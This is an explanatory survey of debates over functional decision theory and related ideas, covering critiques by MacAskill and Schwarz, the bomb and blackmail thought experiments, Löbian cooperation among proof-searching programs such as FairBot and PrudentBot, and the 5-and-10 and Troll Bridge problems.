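Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, commented on MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that, as he understood it, MIRI intended FDT as an umbrella term for a family of theories, to convey the main points without too many commitments. Its vagueness was "partly by design". Demski thought that UDT illustrated most of those points more concretely because it has a clear standard of success, under which the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility under the agent's own prior. Applying this standard to a single-player problem that fits on a game tree requires no logical counterfactuals. He also admitted that the term didn't fit the family very well, because the FDT paper specifically calls for graphs and some theories he would include don't have them.

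Schmied (2026) writes in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* that many people picture FDT as something close to Yudkowsky's older timeless decision theory. Such an agent does worse than a UDT agent in counterfactual mugging when the coin toss was fixed from the start, because it no longer gives any weight to a side of the coin that could never have come up.

Demski's comment is good evidence of what defenders have in mind, but it only partly addresses the philosopher Will MacAskill's question about what follows from the published theory. When Demski told him that "does best" means best according to the prior, MacAskill found it striking that the paper never mentions this criterion. Demski answered that the paper had concentrated on the hardest cases, where uncertainty about logic makes the criterion unclear.

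### A referee's report

Referees' reports normally stay private, but Wolfgang Schwarz, an academic decision theorist, published most of his report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper about functional decision theory. He did so because the two were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their theory had made so little headway inside it. Schwarz (2018) says in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he recommended accepting a resubmission with major revisions. The editors rejected the paper because it had already been through one round of review, a decision he found understandable.

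He recommended this because he thought the paper had a significant point but didn't make it clearly, place it properly in the literature or support it with coherent arguments. He kept these reasons separate from his reasons for thinking FDT wrong. He is rarely convinced by the papers journals publish, so he didn't treat being unconvinced as a reason to reject this one.

In the most useful part of his report, Schwarz points out that Yudkowsky and Soares treat two questions as one: what would happen if the agent took one box, and what would happen if FDT returned "one box". If both boxes are transparent and the one that might have held a million is visibly empty, then by the normal rules of English, someone who took only that box would get nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares want to say that the agent would get a million, which is plausible only as a claim about what would happen if FDT returned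 "one box".

In blackmail cases, asking what would happen if the agent performed an act cannot be the same as asking what would happen if FDT output that act. The FDT agent prefers to refuse because it considers a world where no blackmailer turns up, and in that world nobody refuses anything. Schwarz added that if FDT's proponents meant the question about the act, FDT would be a special case of CDT, since many causal theorists define expected utility in those words. He asked them to drop every claim about what would happen if the agent acted and to state the theory purely in terms of FDT's output.

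Schwarz's next worry was that FDT requires agents to suppose something impossible. Mathematicians reason from false assumptions to reach a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. If agents reasoned this way, supposing that FDT returns "two boxes" would imply both that the second box is empty and that it holds a million. Schwarz also asked whether, when an agent imagines FDT giving a different answer to one problem, its answers to all other problems stay the same. If they don't, the agent may end up choosing an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different kind of problem.

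He also objected that the criticisms of CDT and EDT were largely unoriginal or mistaken, and that the authors mentioned neither David Gauthier nor Justin Fisher, who had both defended similar ideas. (The public version lists one work by Gauthier among its forerunners, though not Fisher's.)

Schwarz's main example against functional decision theory is a person who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer predicts people well but not perfectly, and nothing like this will ever happen again. Schwarz calls it insane not to pay. He grants that Yudkowsky and Soares would call it irrational to pay, and that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

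Schwarz also offered a case in which FDT agents seem to do worse all round. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he values existing even miserably. So FDT tells him to have children. The first commenter objected that the story was logically impossible, because the chain of reluctant fathers has to start somewhere. Schwarz replied that none of his cases involved certainty. The father only probably followed FDT, just as the blackmailer only probably predicts correctly. This reply settled the part of the argument that was about how to read the examples.

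A paper related to the rejected one passed peer review at another journal. The *Journal of Philosophy* published Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* in 2020, three years after MIRI announced it. In the 2017 abstract, EDT and CDT both face "fatal counterexamples". The published abstract keeps the counterexamples but drops the word "fatal". *Cheating Death in Damascus* still relies on subjunctive dependence, and neither journal's decision provided a way to construct the graph.

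### Whether two machines compute the same thing

MacAskill wrote his critique of functional decision theory (FDT) quickly, after Carl Shulman suggested a low-effort attempt to find out why many rationalists take FDT seriously and academic decision theorists don't. His deepest objection is that no fact determines whether two physical processes compute the same function.

MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that puts a minus sign in front of results where we would expect none and omits it where we would expect one. If the sign means the same thing in that country as it does here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then negates it, so the two calculators compute different functions. If the sign marks positive numbers there, they compute the same function in different notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes, and no deeper fact about which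 description is right. The same goes for a predictor who simulates an agent. On one reading of her machine's outputs, she runs the agent's algorithm and the agent should take one box, and on another reading she doesn't and the agent should take both.

On most philosophical accounts of when a physical process carries out a given computation, a single process carries out a great many at once. MacAskill points out that some part of the US economy might happen to match FDT's algorithm. An agent choosing between boxes would then have to imagine a different economy for each choice.

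Demski said this was obviously a big challenge. He thought he needed facts about computation anyway, for example to say which systems suffer, if suffering depends on what a system computes. He also suggested that logical counterfactuals might be subjective, like a Bayesian's prior. A commenter in a 2026 discussion of FDT proposed a more definite test, that two processes are linked if knowing one's output helps you work out the other's. By that test, the foreign calculator's notation makes no difference.

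The commenter's example was a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of an agent, written in programming languages that differ only in that capital and small letters swap roles. Translating between the languages provably never changes what a program does, so an agent that supposes "I cooperate" can deduce, without any statistics, that its twin cooperates. This is a good answer to the calculator example, but it works only where such a proof is possible, which is not the case for most of MacAskill's predictors.

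In a hypothetical version of Newcomb's problem, Scots tend to take one box, the English tend to take both, and the predictor knows only where the agent comes from. She doesn't run anything like the agent's algorithm, so on the most natural reading an FDT agent treats the link as a mere correlation and takes both boxes. Yet the appeal of taking one box didn't seem to depend on the predictor's methods. MacAskill concluded that without an account of the counterfactuals FDT was "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note".

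Demski gave two replies about the Scots. The first is that defenders of FDT could accept taking both boxes there. The second is that the agent's reasoning could be partly linked to that of the Scots. Suppose a tenth of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and this is connected with why they take both boxes. If the agent is one of them and had reasoned differently, the rest of that tenth might have too, though a 10% change may not be enough to alter the prediction. Both replies are reasonable, but they can lead to different choices in the same problem, which rather supports MacAskill's complaint.

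MacAskill and Demski also cleared up a misunderstanding that arose because MacAskill was scoring individual acts while Demski was scoring policies, or rules for responding to what one learns. MacAskill tested Demski's criterion on someone who expected to prefer avocado to hummus in a sandwich, then tasted both and preferred hummus. He argued that avocado is still the best choice under the prior, so the criterion gives an absurd result. Demski answered that UDT compares policies, and that even before the tasting, "eat whichever I turn out to like" has a higher expected value than "eat avocado regardless".

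### The bomb

In MacAskill's best-known case, that difference determines whether the agent lives. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent. She put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and nothing there if it took Left. Her failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note explaining that she had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor. MacAskill says that an FDT agent takes Left and burns to death.

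Whether that is so depends on how bad the agent thinks burning is. Let D be the dollar loss the agent would find equally bad. The policies specify what the agent does if it sees the bomb. If Left is empty, the agent takes it for free.

| Policy on seeing a bomb | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong (10⁻²⁴) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | No bomb, costs $0 | Bomb, costs D | 10⁻²⁴ × D |
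| Take Right | Bomb, costs $100 | No bomb, costs $0 | Just under $100 |

Before the agent sees the bomb, Left is the better policy only if D, the dollar value the agent places on not burning, is below about $10²⁶. If D is $10 million, the Left policy costs a hundred-quadrillionth of a dollar on average. An agent that would not accept any chance of burning, however small, to save $100 has no finite D and takes Right under FDT as well. After the agent has seen the bomb, Left costs D and Right costs $100, so Right is better for anyone who would rather lose $100 than burn.

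A reader asked in 2026 why an FDT agent couldn't just follow the rule "take Left, unless there is a bomb in it". It could, but that rule is the policy in the second row, which costs $100 nearly every time.

Neither side disputes this arithmetic. MacAskill appeals to a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of its situation and of what each act will bring should take the act with the highest payoff. For him, how the agent got there doesn't matter once it can see the bomb. Demski compares his opponent to a gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, lost, and now complains that the bet was irrational. He thinks a decision problem should always specify how agents come to be in it, and that agents should be scored over that whole process.

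Yudkowsky and Soares had accepted a milder version of the same result two years before. Their blackmailer can do $1,000,000 of damage, wants $1,000, and threatens only people who she predicts will pay. If she wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time, people who refuse lose $900 on average and people who pay lose $1,000. So an FDT agent refuses, even when it is holding the letter and knows that the prediction was wrong. (There is a slip in their next figure. They write that the agent pays if the chance of error is 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average. The break-even point is 0.1%.)

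The original bomb story also doesn't specify what the predictor's simulation of the agent sees when it looks into Left, as one commenter's question brought out. If the simulation sees no bomb, it will take Left, so the predictor will leave Left empty. A real agent that sees a bomb there then knows that the predictor made a mistake. In this case, what the agent does on seeing a bomb had no influence on the prediction, so UDT agrees with MacAskill that the agent should take Right.

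Now suppose the simulation does see a bomb. The agent can't tell whether it is the simulation, and a UDT agent takes Left to spare the real one $100. A person who cares only about "me" would reason that a simulation has nothing to lose, and would take Right. UDT can't accommodate such values, as Dai had already noted in the list. The commenter thought this was a real problem for applying UDT to humans, but not for designing an AI, which doesn't need such values.

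Schmied rewrote the case so that this question can't arise. In his version, Bomb*, both boxes are transparent and the prediction is explicitly about what the agent does on seeing a bomb. He also replaced the $100 with a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up. An FDT agent that cares little enough about tiny risks still burns, and people who found the first version absurd have no reason to find the second less so.

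### Act or policy

In 2023 the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog debated functional decision theory (FDT) with Heighn, a LessWrong member who defends it. Their exchange includes *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*. The first reply in the series, *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, describes FDT as roughly the view that you should act in ways such that agents who act in those ways do best. This is not quite right, because if read as a statistical claim, it also implies that people shouldn't smoke in the smoking lesion problem, where non-smokers are healthier, whereas an FDT agent smokes.

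By the last post, the critic had reduced the argument to four disagreements and thought only one really mattered. It was whether the rational choice can differ from the choice that the best type of agent to be would make. The critic thought it can. FDT's defenders either don't accept the distinction or think a good theory shouldn't keep it.

The critic returned in June 2026 with a longer essay that made two charges. The first is that FDT has no real content, because nothing determines how other functions would behave if the agent's function had a different output. The second is that it implies that people should set themselves on fire for no benefit. The critic says that nobody can derive the correct answer from FDT in any situation, and accordingly writes of the judgements that it "supposedly" gives. The second charge therefore has to mean that if someone filled the gap in the way FDT's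 defenders intend, the theory would still give absurd advice in Bomb.

The critic also considers an obvious repair, in which the agent asks how much money it would expect to have on learning that its algorithm takes one box. Suppose the predictor only checks for a gene that often goes with taking both boxes. Learning that its algorithm takes one box would be evidence that the agent lacks the gene, so the repaired agent takes one box, although its decision has no influence on whether it has the gene. The critic takes this as a refutation, because the result is just EDT without updating. But Yudkowsky and Soares had already mentioned colleagues who hoped to define an evidential version of FDT, and those colleagues may see the result more as a description of what they are trying to build than as a refutation.

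Several replies to the essay argued that CDT has the same problem. A causal theorist who asks what would happen in the nearest possible world where the agent acts differently must also use judgement to decide which world is nearest. This is partly right, but causal theorists are choosing among possible worlds, while FDT has to reason about logically impossible ones.

A week or so later, in July 2026, Schmied proposed a truce. Everyone agrees that you should bind yourself in advance not to pay a blackmailer who predicts you, if you can. Schmied therefore suggests making one "great commitment" now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed yourself to. Schmied calls the study of what this commitment covers commitment theory, and says that it leads to the same choices as FDT. Academic philosophers can still call the choice of Left irrational while seeing why someone might want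 to be bound to it, and defenders of FDT get the behaviour they wanted without having to win the argument over the word "rational".

Framing the dispute in terms of commitment is neat but less neutral than it looks. Yudkowsky and Soares pointed out that an agent following causal decision theory (CDT) would stop using it for future predictions but keep using it for predictions already made. The predictor in Bomb is long dead, so under CDT a commitment made today can't influence what she put in the box, and a causal theorist has no reason to extend the commitment to her. Schmied would reply that practically nobody has been predicting real people closely enough for this to matter. That is probably true, but it doesn't answer the objection within the thought experiment. He also says that people would still need the correct counterfactuals, since commitment theory deals only with whether to judge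 things from before or after an observation.

Wei Dai objected in the comments on *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* that winning the argument over what "rational" means was much more important than making the recommendations palatable, partly because he had little idea what this kind of decision theory concretely recommends. He didn't want to concede that people should force their future selves to be irrational until someone had ruled out a more elegant account in which people do what is rational at all times. Schmied replied that rationality might have two facets and that starting with smaller claims can help a conversation along, though he had not yet tried the approach in person.

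A reader of Schmied's site thought the whole thing was familiar from ethics. Act utilitarians judge each act by its results, while rule utilitarians judge rules and then ask whether an act follows the best one. Similarly, the best algorithm to choose need not produce the rational act. Schmied disagreed, because FDT's defenders make the stranger claim that the act which looks irrational on the spot is the correct one. He thinks they are right but haven't explained why. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, a summary of his series, Schmied starts from the truce and goes on to argue that the full theory makes no sense without metaphysical claims, and that those claims are true.

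### What has moved since 2018

The dispute over what FDT means has changed the most. Schwarz had to guess whether FDT was about acts or outputs. Since Demski's comments, critics at least have a stated claim to assess, which is that FDT is supposed to pick the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior. But it is as unclear as it was in 2017 what would make an arrow in the graph correct.

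The dispute over validity has made some progress on the impossible supposition. Schwarz argued that an agent certain of elementary arithmetic can't coherently give any probability to a mathematical falsehood. Demski replied that researchers now have logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements without requiring an agent to be certain of everything that follows from what it knows. He conceded that it had so far yielded only something closer to EDT's conditional probabilities than to the counterfactuals that FDT needs. Schwarz also doubted that a theorem by James Joyce, which derives expected utility maximization from conditions on an agent's preferences and beliefs, carries over to FDT as its authors say. The theorem assumes coherent probabilities, and nobody in these exchanges has responded to this objection.

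Another disputed claim is that FDT agents do at least as well as any rival in every "fair" problem. Yudkowsky and Soares never managed to define fairness. They give the awkward example of a game that punishes anyone who acts as a copy of the FDT agent would, so the FDT agent always loses. Demski agreed that this was a failing of the paper. He proposes using only single-player game trees, which cannot express unfair problems. This makes the claim true and precise, but mostly because the winning policy is defined as the one with the highest expected utility in advance.

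There has been little progress on whether functional decision theory is suitable for building into an AI. Schwarz said that Newcomb's problem practically never arises in worlds like ours. To build an agent that does well in such a world, he would use causal decision theory (CDT) and change what the agent wants. Under CDT, a prisoner who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own does best by staying silent, and a proud enough victim will refuse to pay a blackmailer. MacAskill expects the right procedure to code into an AI to be far messier than any of these theories. Demski suggested that a robot that plays repeatedly against an exact copy of itself might find it easier to learn that it controls the copy than to learn that the two run on separate computers and are causally independent. People could test this, but none of the three reported an experiment.

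The two sides still disagree about relevance, though they now describe the disagreement better. Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He prefers to ask which theory gives better results across many decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them, and CDT generally does better on that test. He says he can't prove his test is the better one. Demski's strongest argument is that CDT and EDT agents choosing a procedure for later problems would in many cases pick FDT over their own, while an FDT agent would pick FDT again. MacAskill can accept that without giving up CDT. He suggests applying CDT separately to acts, characters and rules, so that it can be right to become someone who cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas but still wrong to cooperate in a particular one.

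## Programs that cooperate by proving things about each other

It is hard to settle whether cooperating in a single prisoner's dilemma is rational for people, partly because nobody can read their reasoning. The question is easier for programs. Suppose two players each write a program that will play the game once, and each program receives the other's source code before it moves. With the payoffs from Dai's example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting still scores higher against any fixed move, but the other program's move may now depend on the code it reads.

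In the 1980s J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting something else, because the opponent's program would then defect. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot. Two CliqueBots defect against each other if even one variable name differs. Two programs that each ran the other's code to see what it does would simulate each other forever. Barasz and colleagues instead had each program look for a proof of what the other will do.

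### Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms about the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can express statements like "this program returns 1" and "PA proves φ". They write the latter as □φ, and they write ⊢ for "proves". In 1955 Martin Löb published the following theorem:

If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

In words, if PA proves that φ is true whenever φ is provable, then PA proves φ. So PA proves □φ → φ only for statements φ that it proves anyway, which is odd because one would expect it to prove this for every φ. If φ is a contradiction, □φ → φ means that PA is consistent. This gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

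The proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself by quining, the trick that Dai's agent uses to know its own code.

1. Let ψ be equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ", or □ψ → φ.
2. Suppose ψ is provable. Then □ψ → φ is provable. So is □ψ, since PA can check the proof of ψ. Together these give a proof of φ. So □ψ → □φ.
3. By assumption □φ → φ, so □ψ → φ.
4. But that is just ψ. PA has now proved ψ, so it also proves □ψ, and by line 3 it proves φ.

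### From a forum puzzle to a theorem

Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, applied the theorem to cooperation in *AI cooperation in practice* (2010). He began by asking what a certain program would return. The program has access to its own source code and checks every possible proof up to some enormous length. If it finds a proof that it returns 1, it returns 1. Otherwise it returns 0.

The program returns 1, though several commenters said 0. One argued that to work out whether it returns 1, the program would first have to work out the same thing again, and so on until it ran out of steps. Another thought that the answer depended on how someone wrote the code. But the program only checks proofs one at a time, which is a finite mechanical task, and never runs itself. Let φ be "the program returns 1". Anyone who reads the code can see that if a proof of φ exists within the limit, φ is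 true. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then implies that φ is provable, so the program finds the proof and returns 1.

A reader asked whether the same construction would also prove that the program returns 2, then saw the mistake. The step from "provable" to "true" doesn't work for every statement. It works for "the program returns 1" because the code returns 1 if it finds a proof of that statement, but the code has no similar rule for 2.

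In Slepnev's harder puzzle, two different programs each return 1, meaning "cooperate", if they find a proof that both return the same value. He meant this as an exact version of a strategy Yudkowsky had described in words, roughly "I cooperate if and only if I expect you to cooperate if and only if I cooperate". A commenter recalled the objection that this strategy gives no consistent answer against a rock that always defects. If the program defects, the two match, so it should cooperate, but then they no longer match.

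If the program cooperates exactly when it can prove that its move matches the rock's, it has a consistent move. A proof of a match would make it cooperate while the rock defects, so the proof would be wrong. Assuming PA is sound, no such proof exists, and the program defects. Its move then matches the rock's, but it can't prove this. In Yudkowsky's sentence, "expect" could mean "correctly believe" or "can prove", and the objection works only on the first reading.

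Slepnev had studied the logic for four days and warned that his proof was probably wrong or incomplete. Readers checked it, and he later posted parts of a draft paper as *Loebian cooperation version 2*. There he found a problem with his claim that this kind of cooperation survives small changes to the code. If a "small change" means one that leaves the program's behaviour the same against every opponent, then CliqueBot survives small changes too, by definition. He instead had to define an exact set of programs and prove that any two of them cooperate.

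### FairBot meets its copy

Barasz and colleagues developed their paper at a MIRI workshop in April 2013, and a post about it appeared on LessWrong that June. Their program FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. If PA is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

When FairBot plays a copy of itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem possible, because in either case each program's choice would be justified by the other's. To see which happens, let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

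1. FairBot 1 cooperates if it finds a proof of B, so □B → A. Likewise □A → B.
2. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each, so □(A ∧ B) → □A ∧ □B.
3. Putting these together, □(A ∧ B) → A ∧ B.
4. PA can prove line 3 by inspecting the two programs. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

So both programs find the proof they are searching for and cooperate, because each cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. Two programs that instead defect if they find a proof of defection, and cooperate otherwise, would defect against each other by the same four steps.

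The derivation doesn't require the programs to have the same text. They can be in different programming languages and even search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as those systems have enough in common. Barasz and colleagues credit Slepnev with the first proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, a 2025 paper, repeats the proof in an appendix as standard background.

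### Computing the answer

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, and so gets 3 when it could get 5 by defecting. PrudentBot fixes this with an extra condition. It cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs the stronger system to cooperate with FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates, and PA can't prove that no such proof exists without the added axiom.

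These programs, apart from CliqueBot, are what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on whether certain statements are provable, and those statements may concern only the opponent's moves against it and against simpler modal agents. In symbols, with C for cooperate, D for defect and ⊥ for a contradiction:

- FairBot: [FB(X) = C] ↔ □[X(FB) = C]
- PrudentBot: [PB(X) = C] ↔ □[X(PB) = C] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → [X(DB) = D])

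When two modal agents meet, their formulas refer to each other. Earlier attempts to find mutually consistent strategies often yielded several solutions or none, but a theorem of provability logic guarantees exactly one for modal agents. One can find it by computing each agent's move at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. A statement counts as provable at a level if it is true at every lower level. Nothing lies below level 0, so everything counts as provable there, even a contradiction. Each agent's move eventually stops changing from one level to the next, and that final move is the agent's real move.

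| Move being calculated | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |

In the last row, PrudentBot's extra condition concerns only levels where PA counts as consistent, which start at level 1. CooperateBot first fails the condition at level 1, so PrudentBot's move changes at level 2.

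The full results follow, with the payoff to the program named on the left in brackets.

| | FairBot | PrudentBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | C (3) | C (3) | C (3) | D (1) |
| PrudentBot | C (3) | C (3) | D (5) | D (1) |
| CooperateBot | C (3) | C (0) | C (3) | C (0) |
| DefectBot | D (1) | D (1) | D (5) | D (1) |

Two of the paper's authors wrote a program that checks results like these. The work grew out of an older argument in which Anatol Rapoport, beginning in the 1960s, and later Douglas Hofstadter held that two rational players who know they reason alike should cooperate, while the economist Ken Binmore rejected cooperation as irrational. Nobody could compute who was right because nobody had defined "reason alike." For modal agents, filling in a table settles any disagreement about who cooperates with whom.

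The formalism doesn't settle whether PrudentBot is right to exploit CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues argue that it is, using the example of someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect people. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital but won't, so with suitable payoffs it is a CooperateBot. Yet nobody feels obliged to cooperate with it by infecting their friends. The example is a good reason not to treat everything in a payoff table as a person, but it won't persuade someone worried about exploiting CooperateBots that are people.

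"Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" also fails to show that PrudentBot is the best modal agent. No program does best against every opponent, since for any program X someone can write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. Several weaker definitions of "best" failed too, and the paper leaves the problem open. It also considers whether its results mean that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, and answers "In a word, no, not yet", because real agents don't exchange perfectly reliable source code.

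### Agents that have to stop searching

A FairBot with no limit on its proof search never returns an answer if no proof exists. Barasz and colleagues proved their theorems about arithmetical formulas instead of runnable programs, called this a "bait-and-switch", and relied on the existence of bounded versions of the theorems. Slepnev's draft had stated a bounded version of Löb's theorem but left the proof blank. A reader found terms missing from his symbol count, and Slepnev said the statement was surprisingly tricky to get right.

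Andrew Critch proved a version, published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019 (cited in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, 2022). Take a statement φ(k) about a number k, and a limit on proof length that grows fast enough with k. Suppose PA proves that, for every large enough k, φ(k) is true if it has a proof within the limit. Then PA proves φ(k) for every large enough k. So FairBots that search only for proofs up to a fixed length still cooperate, if that length is great enough. The cooperation result therefore applies to actual programs as well as to the formulas, at least in principle.

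In practice, the search for a proof may take too long to be practical, and people who enter tournaments use cruder methods. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), host Daniel Filan recalled a tournament of programs that could read each other's code. Many entrants cooperated with any program that contained a particular string of characters, which they took to mean "I will cooperate with you". Filan doubted that this made sense on reflection, but thought such tricks could be better than nothing for a program that can't do much computation.

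### What the Agda proof covers

In 2016 Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Benya Fallenstein wrote *Löb's Theorem*, which formalizes the theorem in the proof assistant Agda. It contains three formalizations that assume progressively less:

- In the first, which takes 12 lines, Löb's theorem is a basic rule of a tiny formal language. Agda checks that adding the rule doesn't make the language inconsistent, which is much less than proving the theorem.
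- In the second, which takes about a hundred lines, the language has self-referential sentences built in, and Agda checks a proof of the theorem from them.
- The third constructs those sentences, and assumes only an operation that turns a piece of code into a quotation of itself.

They then define programs that play the prisoner's dilemma, including CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot. They prove that CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot never does, but leave the proof that this version of FairBot cooperates with itself "as an exercise for the reader". An appendix does contain a checked proof, in a simpler language that again has Löb's theorem as a rule but has no general definition of a program that plays the game. There, Agda checks that if □A → B and □B → A, then A and B both hold. This is the central step of the FairBot argument, but a human still has to see that A and B stand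 for the two FairBots' moves. The formalization includes neither PrudentBot nor an actual search for proofs.

This made the assumptions explicit but didn't settle a dispute, since by 2016 nobody seems to have doubted the derivation. For example, the appendix specifies that a proof of A gives a proof of □A, but that A → □A is not a rule, because a statement can be true without being provable.

### Five and ten

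The theorem that lets FairBots cooperate can also make an agent choose $5 over $10. The LessWrong wiki's entry on the problem, *5-and-10*, explains this informally. An agent that wants money reasons that it will never take the $5, so "I take the $5" is false. In logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, so the agent can prove "if I take the $5, I get a million" and therefore takes the $5.

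Put like that, it sounds like a joke about a badly designed agent. Fallenstein had pointed out that such spurious proofs were a problem for UDT, and Nesov and another forum member asked for a formal version. Slepnev gave one in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). His first attempt failed because it needed a proof long enough to contain statements about itself. In the version that worked, a separate program searches for the proof:

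- The world pays $5 if the agent takes the $5, and otherwise $10.
- The agent receives a proof from the search program. If the proof is valid and shows that some action yields an amount that no other action exceeds, the agent takes that action. If not, it decides in some other way.
- X is the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it doesn't, it gets at most $5".
- The search program goes through all proofs until it finds a proof of X, which it hands to the agent.

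Suppose X is provable. The search program finds the proof, and the agent takes the $5. The first half of X is then true because the agent gets $5, and the second half is true because its "if" part is false. So □X → X, and by Löb's theorem X is provable. The agent therefore takes the $5 because the program finds a valid proof of X, and X is true.

This showed that a sound proof system isn't enough to protect the agent, a question some people had raised. It also showed that the problem comes from how the agent looks for proofs, since proof searchers in some earlier posts avoided it by construction. Slepnev thought the problem could also arise by accident. If the world does a long calculation before paying the $10, the proof in favour of the $10 gets longer, while the spurious proof need not include that calculation and can stay short. An agent that starts with actions likely to have short proofs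 may find the spurious one first.

One remedy is the chicken rule, under which an agent immediately takes any action it proves it won't take. As long as its logic is consistent, it can then never prove that it won't take an action, so it can't prove a conditional about that action merely by showing that the "if" part is false.

People still disagree about how much the problem matters. A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* thought that it arises only because researchers use the "if" of logic in place of the "if" of "what would happen if", and that nobody should be surprised when this fails. That diagnosis seems right for Slepnev's agent, but changing the logic doesn't remove the difficulty. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a similar problem in logical induction, which sets probabilities through the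 bets of imaginary traders. A trader can make any bet about what follows from an action the agent never takes. The bet never settles, so the trader never loses money, and its bets can keep the agent from trying the action.

### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) presents a result by Sam Eisenstat as a story. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or go through a stream, which is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, leaving the agent with −10, if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the simplest version, this means that the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic (PA) is inconsistent. The agent uses PA to look for proofs about what each action yields, and crosses only if it finds a proof that crossing yields 0 or 10.

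1. Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10, and suppose the agent crosses anyway.
2. According to its code, PA must also have proved that crossing yields 0 or 10.
3. Crossing can't yield two different amounts, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross. But PA can also trace the agent's code and prove that it does. So PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing yields −10.
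5. So if PA proves that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10.

The agent goes through the stream. Demski's post left out some lines of step 3. A reader who got stuck there worked them out and posted them, so others can now check the whole derivation.

Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode, as if walking across could make arithmetic inconsistent. Demski doesn't object to the decision itself, since an agent that acts only on proof can't establish that its logic is consistent. In *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, which gives the mathematics without the troll, Eisenstat calls such reasoning causally backwards. The proof search causes the action, but the agent reasons from the action to what the search must have found. Pearl's method for causal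 graphs cuts the link between an action and its causes, but logic has no good equivalent yet.

The agent looks worse in a version with probabilities. It takes the action with the higher expected utility, except that a chicken rule makes it cross if it assigns crossing probability zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. A commenter, Sauer, thought that an agent confident but not certain of its own consistency would cross. Demski agreed that it seems it should, but a similar argument by Löb's theorem still works, and an agent that trusts proofs becomes certain of the explosion. It refuses to cross even if the explosion would lower its utility by only 0.000001, although crossing would then be worth the risk unless the chance of an explosion were above about 99.99999%.

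The first commenter argued that the agent that relies on proofs is right not to cross. If it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so proved its own consistency, which means it is inconsistent and the bridge blows up. Demski compared this to a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves but doesn't play it, reasoning that only bad players put their queen in danger and that a bad player would bungle the rest. When questioned, Demski conceded that it can be sensible to expect more mistakes after a move that looks foolish, but still objected to the reasoning of a player for whom the move looks foolish only because of the mistakes expected after it. Demski then suggested concentrating on the probabilistic agent, which could take a calculated risk and has no independent reason to think crossing is foolish.

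Another commenter thought that the agent's conclusion was correct for an outside observer, who would infer a fault on seeing it step onto the bridge, but wrong for the agent to use in deciding. This is close to the old argument between CDT and EDT. Readers could disagree in that argument because C had no definition, but here the code makes clear what the agent means by "if I cross", and readers disagree about whether a good agent should mean that.

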